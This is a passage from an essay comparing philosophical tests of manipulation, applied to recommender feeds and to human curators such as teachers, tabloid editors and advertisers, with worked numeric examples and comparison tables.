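B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time. In the earlier example, Ruth's liking for cooking rose from 2 in January to 6 in June. It would have reached 3 with a chronological feed and 5 with a random one. If it moves in equal monthly steps, the gaps from February to June are:

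| Baseline | Monthly gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 9 |
| Random feed | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3 |

With a budget of 5 and a cap of 2, the app breaks both limits if the baseline is the chronological feed and neither if it is the random feed. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for teaching software. They also leave B, δ and the measure of distance open.

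Because the formula adds up the gap each month, even a small change uses up the budget if it lasts. If Ruth's gap from the random feed stayed at 1 point, she would be over budget by September. Oddly, this makes the rule stricter with a teacher who gives a pupil a lifelong love of novels than with an advertiser who starts a two-week craze.

Kanwal and Tran also describe the cap as a limit on speed, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. Ruth could move 1.9 points in a month without breaking it. And because the formula compares averages, a ranking with an even chance of raising or lowering her liking by 3 points would show no gap. An operator could fix both problems by capping the month-to-month change and measuring the distance in each possible outcome before averaging.

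A harder problem is that people's existing preferences may be bad for them. An app that helped a compulsive gambler lose his taste for betting would quickly exceed a limit on how far his preferences may shift from what they would be without the app. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline fails in cases like addiction.

### Where the answers differ

| Curator | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Four marks | Bounded influence |
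|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature teacher | Passes | Passes if she wants pupils to see what is good in the book | Intent, slight incentive | May fail if the taste lasts |
| Tabloid editor | Mostly passes | Fails | Incentive, intent, possible harm | Passes if the baseline is a rival tabloid |
| Advertisement to children | Fails | Fails | All four, if it harms them | Passes if it has little effect |
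| Public radio playlist | Close call | Depends on what counts as a reason | Intent, some covertness | Probably passes |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Depends on what users believe and staff intended | Fails | Incentive likely, the rest uncertain | Depends on the baseline |
| Feed asked to broaden taste | Passes | Depends on how it picks songs | Intent if it plans the change, little covertness or harm | Fails if the baseline is her usual music |

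The cereal advertisement does badly on every test of method, but it can pass the limit on the size of an influence if it doesn't work very well. That seems too lenient. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, point out that many ethical objections to an influence depend on how it operates and whose interests it serves, not on whether it works. A company that tries to deceive four-year-olds has treated them badly even if the advertisement doesn't change what they eat.

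The limit is too strict for the music app, because Ruth asked for a large change in her taste. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that telling welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires knowing a person's wishes about her own preferences, though they admit that a system might learn to change those wishes too.

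But tests that judge influence by its method can miss influence that is open and very strong. A Chinese pupil who knew the government's stated aim for its new textbooks might not be under hidden influence, yet the books could still change her views a lot. A limit on the size of the change would at least draw attention to such cases.

### Whether the line separates people from software

None of these tests cleanly separates humans from software. The music app does better than the cereal company on all three tests of method, and a feed and a tabloid that both choose whatever sells fail Klenk's test for the same reason. In that respect, the defender is right to ask for one standard.

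The test for hidden influence is the one most likely to favor software. Susser and colleagues require an intention, so an operator might escape blame for a shift in preferences that a person would be blamed for planning. Klenk's appeal to function instead of intention removes this advantage.

Susser and colleagues instead distinguish manipulators from society at large. A girl may give up on engineering because everyone around her thinks it is for boys. This isn't manipulation in their sense, because nobody is using what they know about her in particular, and it is often hard to say who benefits. They argue that the beneficiaries of online manipulation are easy to find. This distinction answers the objection that some social setting always shapes people's choices, but it groups the door-to-door salesman with the targeted advertisement.

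### When a difference of degree is enough

A difference of degree can be large enough to justify special concern, so the defender can't dismiss concern about feeds just by saying that they differ from tabloids only in degree. Bicycles and forty-ton trucks can both run people over, but truck drivers need a special license because a truck can do much more damage.

Susser and Grimaldi say that targeted advertising is the same in principle as television or billboard advertising, but more precise. Television advertisers mostly exploit weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, whereas online advertisers can exploit one person's. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said the report was misleading and denied that the document was for targeting advertisements.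 Susser and colleagues have no doubt that targeting teenagers in this way would be manipulative.

A magazine for teenagers could run diet advertisements, knowing that many of its readers felt insecure, but it couldn't show one to a particular girl on the evening she felt worst. An advertiser could move from the first practice to the second in small steps, each with a slightly narrower audience or slightly better timing. Perhaps nobody can say at which step this became seriously wrong, but that doesn't make the last step as harmless as the first.

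The tests differ in what they treat as a matter of degree. For Klenk, an action either is manipulative or isn't, and only its wrongness comes in degrees. Sunstein, whose definition Klenk discusses, calls an influence manipulative "to the extent that" it fails to engage a person's capacity to reflect. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. They would require little of a system with a slight, passing effect, and much more of one that people use for years and that adapts to each of them.

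Critics who say feeds deserve more scrutiny because they influence people more need a way to measure that influence, and nobody has measured how much feeds change tastes. These critics also have to apply the same standard to older curators. If what matters is how much a curator influences what people value, Globo's soap operas might need closer supervision than a small video app.

### Tests that almost everyone fails

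Another problem with Klenk's test is that almost every curator fails it, so failing is weak evidence that a curator treats their audience badly. Parents often get small children to do things by whatever means work, without trying to show them the reasons, and people who redesign cafeterias often influence diners in the same way. Klenk accepts that both are manipulating. Suppose 50 of 100 curators treat their audiences badly, and a test flags all 50 along with 45 of the others. Learning that a curator failed should then raise the probability that the curator is one of the bad ones only from 50% to 50/95, or about 53%.

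Other definitions of manipulation have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues discuss one by Kenton and colleagues, which might wrongly include a story that plays on its readers' emotions. If a sad novel counts as manipulation, calling a feed manipulative is not much of a criticism.

Klenk replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible when parents do it. His answer is consistent, but it means that a regulator couldn't use his test alone to decide what to forbid. She would also need a theory of which kinds of indifference are acceptable, and most of the disagreement about feeds would then be about that theory. Klenk acknowledges that it is still a challenge to keep the category of manipulation from being too broad, at least for AI systems that generate content.

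Calling a technology manipulative may not show that it takes away people's autonomy, or control over their lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so critics who also claim a loss of autonomy need separate evidence for it.

The test can give more guidance if we ask how badly a curator fails it. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have used if they had aimed to reveal reasons. For a curator, this could mean making the selection again with that aim and counting what changes. If the teacher would replace one of her ten novels, the tabloid editor five of his ten stories and the video app eight of its ten videos, all three have failed to some extent, but the app has failed most. An operator with stored records could run this comparison on a real feed.

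Someone would still have to decide what people have good reason to watch. A critic might replace every kitchen prank with a cooking lesson. But Ruth may watch pranks because they make her laugh after a long day, which is a good reason. If the person comparing her feed with the tabloid counts that reason, the feed may do better.
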